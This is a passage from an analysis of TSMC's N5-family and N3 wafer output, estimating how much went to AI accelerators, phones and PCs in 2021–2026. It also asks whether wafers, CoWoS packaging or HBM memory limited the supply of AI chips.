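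Export controls left Nvidia with two large stocks of Hopper chips. After the US restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates was 600,000–700,000 chips. TSMC had made most of the wafers for these chips between late 2024 and February 2025. Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. It probably meant to sell them in China once it had permission. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed nearly half of them in the third quarter.

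At 43 GPUs per wafer, the two stocks used 30,000–33,000 wafers, about five days of TSMC's N5-family output in 2025. AMD had a similar but smaller problem with its MI308X. It wrote off $800 million of the chips in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of the write-off in the fourth, when it received export licences and sold some of them.

Epoch AI's estimates of total wafer use include all these adjustments except the die bank. Epoch estimates that logic wafers for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $3.1 billion in 2024 and $7.0 billion in 2025. At its prices of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and about $19,000 for a 3 nm wafer, that would buy 163,000–177,000 wafers in 2024 and 368,000–400,000 in 2025. The true figures should be near the top of each range, since most of these wafers were 5 nm.

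The totals leave out accelerators from other designers, such as Meta and Microsoft. They also leave out supporting chips, such as the NVSwitch networking chips that Nvidia ordered alongside its H100 wafers in 2023. Epoch AI does not model the inventory that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold, so it probably undercounts those two companies' chips.

### The move to N3

Accelerators began to leave the N5 family in 2025. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, describe all the main designers as converging on N3:

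- AMD had already adopted N3 for the MI350X. Its successor, the MI400, has compute dies on TSMC's 2 nm process and other dies on N3.
- Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, a cheaper and simpler version of N3 than the original, and was in production during 2025. The TPU v8 stays on N3.
- Amazon's Trainium3 uses a later version, N3P. Its wafers were due to enter production from early 2026, with most of the output in the second half.
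- Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, also uses N3P and was due to ramp up during 2026.

Google has moved quickly to the TPU v7. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 310,000 TPU v7s and 131,000 TPU v6e chips in the first quarter of 2026, although the v6e figure could be anywhere from 29,000 to 229,000. Amazon was slower to move to Trainium3. Epoch AI notes that some Trainium3 production had begun, but for simplicity it counts all of Amazon's first-quarter production as Trainium2.

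The timing of Nvidia's move matters most for the N5 family, because Nvidia used about three-quarters of the four designers' logic wafers in both 2024 and 2025. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin that year, because Blackwell's design and supply chain were more mature. With a ten-week lag between finished wafer and sale, Blackwells sold in 2026 come from wafers that TSMC finished between late October 2025 and late October 2026. TSMC was converting N5 lines to N3 for most of that period.

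## How was the output divided among phones, PCs and AI, and did it limit AI chip supply?

Phones used most 5 nm wafers in 2021. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 the four largest designers of AI accelerators used at most about 18% of TSMC's N5-family output, though AI's share could have been twice that, judging by TSMC's revenue figures. Packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than N5 wafers did, at least until late 2025.

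### Phones first

The only public breakdown of 5 nm wafers by customer is Counterpoint Research's forecast for 2021. *Foundry Industry's Robust Revenue Growth to Continue in 2021* (2021) forecast that more than 80% of that year's 5 nm wafers would go into smartphones. News sites reported the customer shares from its chart, with Gizchina giving Apple 53% and Qualcomm 24%, and 9to5Mac's *5nm chips* giving Samsung around 5%. Apple's share covered the iPhone's A14 and A15 processors and the M1 chip for Macs. Part of Qualcomm's share also depended on Apple, because Counterpoint thought the iPhone 13 might use a Qualcomm modem.

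Gizchina presented these as shares of TSMC's production, but Counterpoint also counted Samsung's 5 nm wafers. Apple ordered only from TSMC, so its share of TSMC's output was higher than 53%. It would be 56% if Samsung's fabs made only Samsung's own chips, and 75% if they made all of Qualcomm's as well. Counterpoint expected Samsung to win some Qualcomm orders but gave no number. A majority for Apple is also consistent with *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which found that Apple had taken more than half of every new TSMC process since 20 nm.

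According to an industry report carried by Design & Reuse in early 2021, TSMC was using only about 90% of its 5 nm capacity because Apple's orders did not fully replace those lost from Huawei's HiSilicon. The remaining 10% is much less than the 30% that would have to have been idle to reconcile DigiTimes's early capacity figures with TSMC's shipments.

The older 7 nm process already had a wider mix of customers. Counterpoint Research expected phones to account for only 35% of 7 nm wafers in 2021, with AMD taking 27% and Nvidia 21%. The N5 family's customer mix also began to widen in 2022.

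### The customers that arrived from 2022

MediaTek planned to bring its flagship phone chips to TSMC's 4 nm and 5 nm processes in the first half of 2022, according to Counterpoint Research (2021). AMD followed with its Zen 4 processors for PCs and servers and its RDNA 3 graphics chips. Nvidia moved its gaming GPUs to TSMC from Samsung, which had made the previous generation on an 8 nm process. Laoyaoba, a Chinese chip-industry news site, cited a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had prepaid more than $10 billion for GPUs on 5 nm and newer processes. At Epoch AI's price of $17,500 per wafer, $10 billion would buy about 570,000 wafers, so the payment probably covered several years.

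These orders prompted the 2022 expansion, which the DigiTimes report relayed by Zafar attributed to customers other than Apple and MediaTek.

AMD's share is uncertain. DigiTimes expected AMD to become the second-largest 5 nm customer in the second half of 2022 (Chen and Shen, *AMD to ramp up 5nm wafer starts at TSMC in 2H22*). A Taiwanese report relayed by TechPowerUp's *AMD Said to Become TSMC's Third Largest Customer in 2023* (2022) put AMD's use at about 20,000 wafers in the fourth quarter and predicted that it would be the largest 5 nm customer in 2023. If that figure was the quarterly total, AMD used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity. If it was a monthly rate, the share was 13–17%, which fits second place better.

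AMD is unlikely to have been TSMC's largest N5 customer in 2023. TweakTown reported that AMD accounted for 7% of TSMC's revenue that year, compared with 25% for Apple and 11% for Nvidia. Nvidia had grown fastest, as an earlier estimate in PhoneArena's *New report explains why TSMC favors Apple* put its share at only 2.8%. These shares cover every process TSMC sells, so they show which customers were growing but not how many N5 wafers each bought.

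Apple, meanwhile, was moving to 3 nm. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone SoC Node Transition Accelerates* (2025) forecast that more than 80% of Apple's phone chips would use it in 2025. Apple still bought about 130,000 wafers a month that year across all processes, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, but its leading-edge orders were mainly for N3. They also reported that Fab 18, the main site for both N5 and N3, went from four customers in 2020 to 45 in 2025.

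Cheaper phones partly replaced the iPhone on N5 lines. Counterpoint Research expected mid-range phones to move to 5 nm and 4 nm, which would then account for more than a third of all phone processors in 2026. If phone makers sell 1.2 billion phones a year, a third of that is 400 million processors. Saleem's figures for MediaTek's and Qualcomm's production cuts imply 670–750 chips per wafer, so 400 million would take roughly 530,000–600,000 wafers, about a quarter of TSMC's N5-family output in 2025. This estimate includes chips that Samsung would make, but leaves out modems and other phone parts.

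That result is close to Counterpoint Research's May 2021 forecast that phone processors, apparently those for Android phones, would use 25–30% of the industry's 5 nm and 4 nm capacity in 2023–2024.

Counterpoint Research sells more detailed splits. Its *Foundry Wafer Demand Forecast by Application, Q2 2025* (2025) covers annual wafer shipments for phones, AI GPUs, PCs and tablets on processes of 10 nm and below, but the public summary contains no numbers.

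### AI's share in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 7.1% of 3–5 nm wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Nvidia's share rose from 5.4% to 7.4%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* groups the rest under "Other", which includes Apple, Qualcomm, AI designers it does not track, unused capacity and errors in its own estimates, so the category is not a measure of phone and PC use alone.

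In a separate data insight, Epoch AI reports that the same four companies used about 12% in 2025. The two figures differ mainly because they are shares of different totals. The insight assumes that TSMC makes a wafer 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, instead of 10 weeks before its sale, so it compares 2025's accelerators with wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025, when output was lower. Its total is 3.2–3.5 million wafers, compared with 3.83 million for the four quarters of 2025 in the later dataset.

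Both estimates give almost the same number of AI wafers. Twelve per cent of 3.2–3.5 million is 384,000–420,000, and 10% of 3.83 million is 383,000. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the insight uses the change in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories over the year, while the later method assigns inventories to the quarters in which TSMC probably made the wafers. The 10% figure is better for calendar 2025.

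Both percentages include 3 nm wafers and other manufacturers' output, so neither is a share of TSMC's N5 family. The table below converts them using Epoch AI's median estimates. The last two rows are calculations, not figures that Epoch AI publishes.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers, all manufacturers | 2.50 million | 3.83 million |
| Nvidia's accelerator wafers | 135,000 (5.4%) | 283,000 (7.4%) |
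| All four designers' wafers | 177,000 (7.1%) | 383,000 (10%) |
| TSMC's N5-family shipments | 1.53 million | 2.17 million |
| Nvidia's share of N5-family shipments | 9% | 13% |
| Upper limit for all four designers | 12% | 18% |

Nvidia's share is a direct conversion because its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators all use the N5 family. The combined figure is an upper limit because it counts the wafers for AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 as N5, although those chips use N3. Nvidia's 2025 share is 12% to 14% across Epoch AI's range of wafer prices.

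### Evidence for a higher share

TSMC's accounts suggest a larger role for AI than Epoch AI estimates. In January 2026, TSMC said that AI accelerators had brought in a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue, or $21–23 billion if that means 17–19% of $122 billion. Subtracting the $8.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four designers spent on packaging leaves $12–15 billion for wafers, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of $7.0 billion.

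If all of those wafers were from the N5 family, AI accelerators would account for 33–39% of the family's 2025 revenue. The true share should be lower, since some accelerators had already moved to N3. Nvidia may also pay more per wafer than the average customer, which would make its share of revenue higher than its share of wafers. TSMC's category could also include chips that Epoch AI leaves out. But the gap is large, and Epoch AI may have counted too few AI wafers.

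A Morgan Stanley forecast from February 2025 is also much higher. The bank expected AI processors to use 688,000 wafers that year, including 535,000 for Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025). If these are N5-family wafers, AI's share would be 32%.

They may be CoWoS wafers instead, since the article is unclear about which kind the forecast counts. The total is close to the roughly 640,000 CoWoS wafers implied by Epoch AI's figures for 2025, and the 85,000 wafers for Google's TPU v6 are close to the 81,000 CoWoS wafers that Epoch AI attributes to Google. However, Morgan Stanley valued the wafers at $14.57 billion, or about $21,000 each, which is more than Epoch AI's $12,000–17,000 for CoWoS. The forecast is therefore weak evidence for a higher share, and the revenue comparison is a stronger challenge to Epoch AI's figure.

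AI accelerators used less than half of the family's output in 2025 on either estimate. They may have been its largest single use if the estimate of about a third is right, since phone processors used roughly a quarter on the calculation above, but not if the estimate of 13–18% is right.

### What counts as AI

The answer also depends on which chips count as AI. Nvidia's 13% covers only data-centre accelerators. Its total share is higher because its gaming GPUs use the same process family, but most people would not count those wafers as AI. Server processors and networking chips are harder to classify because both AI and ordinary data centres need them. When asked about demand outside AI, C.C. Wei replied that networking chips were related to AI, even though TSMC calls them non-AI.

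HPC revenue grew from 36% of TSMC's total in 2020 to 58% in 2025, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, but it is a poor measure of AI revenue. Tom's Hardware attributed most of 2024's HPC revenue to AI GPUs and data-centre processors together, a broader group than accelerators. TSMC's figures imply that accelerators made up only 29–33% of HPC revenue in 2025. Apple's Mac processors also count as HPC, as Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* points out, so Apple contributes to growth that many reports attribute to AI.

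Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Revenue Share, Q4 2024* (2025) put 5 nm and 4 nm at 27% of the foundry industry's revenue and credited demand for AI accelerators. That demand can explain revenue growth even if AI chips did not use most of the wafers.

### Did N5 wafers limit AI chips?

In 2023 the shortage was in packaging. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said "it is not the shortage of AI chips", as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2023). Liu blamed CoWoS packaging, for which demand had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Nvidia's die bank supports this account, since Nvidia would have had little reason to store nearly finished H100 wafers if wafers had been the scarce part.

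Liu's estimate that the shortage would last a year and a half was about right. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added lines. The version of CoWoS that Blackwell needs stayed scarce longer than the older version.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers used 64–68% of the world's HBM, by value, during 2024 and 97% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Blackwell was the main cause, because a B300 carries 288 GB of HBM and an H100 only 80 GB. US export restrictions also cut Chinese purchases, which left more HBM for the four designers. The 97% is less certain than the figure of about 90% for all of 2025, because Epoch AI assigns much of Nvidia's year-end stock to the fourth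 quarter. SK Hynix and Micron had nonetheless sold all the HBM they could make in 2025.

Counterpoint Research reported high utilisation of TSMC's N3 and N5 lines in the fourth quarter of 2024, and attributed it to demand for AI accelerators and flagship phones. But full lines do not by themselves limit the supply of AI chips, because AI companies can obtain wafers that would otherwise go to other customers.

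If the four designers use 18% of N5-family wafers, making 10% more accelerators would take another 1.8% of output, or about 2% of the other customers' wafers. Even if AI's share were 39%, the other customers would lose only about 6%. In early 2025, however, the four designers' chips already used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity. Other customers had almost none to give up, so making more accelerators required more packaging lines.

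AI buyers can also afford to pay more. Morgan Stanley suggested in a note, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC may increase wafer pricing by 10% for 2025*, that customers such as Nvidia would accept a 4 nm wafer price increase from about $18,000 to $20,000. At 15–22 B200s per wafer, that would add $90–130 to the cost of each. Logic wafers made up 13% of what the four designers spent on components in 2025, and Culpium puts Nvidia's gross margin above 70%. The same increase would add about $3 to the cost of a phone processor, which is harder to absorb in a cheap phone.

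Outbidding other customers takes time, though. TSMC says it now works with customers two to three years before production, and describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". It does not auction its wafers each month. An AI company that underestimated its needs could therefore be short of wafers for several quarters, even while most N5 wafers went into other products.

By the end of 2025, TSMC was describing wafer supply as a limit. Wei said in November that advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). He did not say which processes this covered, and TSMC counts 7 nm and smaller processes as advanced. In January 2026, Wei said cloud companies had named TSMC's silicon as their bottleneck, ahead of electricity.

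These remarks make it likely that AI companies wanted more wafers than they could get, but they do not show that N5 wafers were the ones in short supply. TSMC was already preparing to convert N5 lines to N3, which would have made little sense if N5 wafers had been scarcer than N3 wafers.

### The N3 shortage of 2026

The strongest case that wafers became the main limit concerns N3. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues argued that N3 capacity had overtaken CoWoS as the bottleneck because all the main accelerator families were moving to N3 at once. They expected AI to use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%. They still contrast sharply with 2025, when Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers combined, according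 to Epoch AI.

Apple and Nvidia competed more directly as a result. In 2025 they mostly bought different processes, with Apple buying N3 and Nvidia the N5 family. Culpium, citing unnamed sources, reported in January 2026 that Apple now had to compete for capacity and that Wei had told Apple in August 2025 to expect its largest price rise in years. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC was giving AI customers priority in 2026. AI customers' large dies and complex packages bring in more revenue, and these customers can commit to orders several years ahead.

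AI chip designers could still gain N3 wafers by outbidding phone makers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated that moving a quarter of these to AI would allow about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. But as AI's share rises, fewer wafers are left to bid for, and at 86% little would remain. TSMC also could not add lines quickly because it lacked cleanroom space, the controlled factory floor that holds the machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 by moving some production steps to other fabs.

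The CoWoS shortage was easing by then, partly because Nvidia and others could send packaging work to outside companies such as Amkor, but the memory shortage was not. Wafers taken from phones would become accelerators only if accelerator designers could also get more HBM, and manufacturers had less reason to make HBM because ordinary memory had become so profitable.
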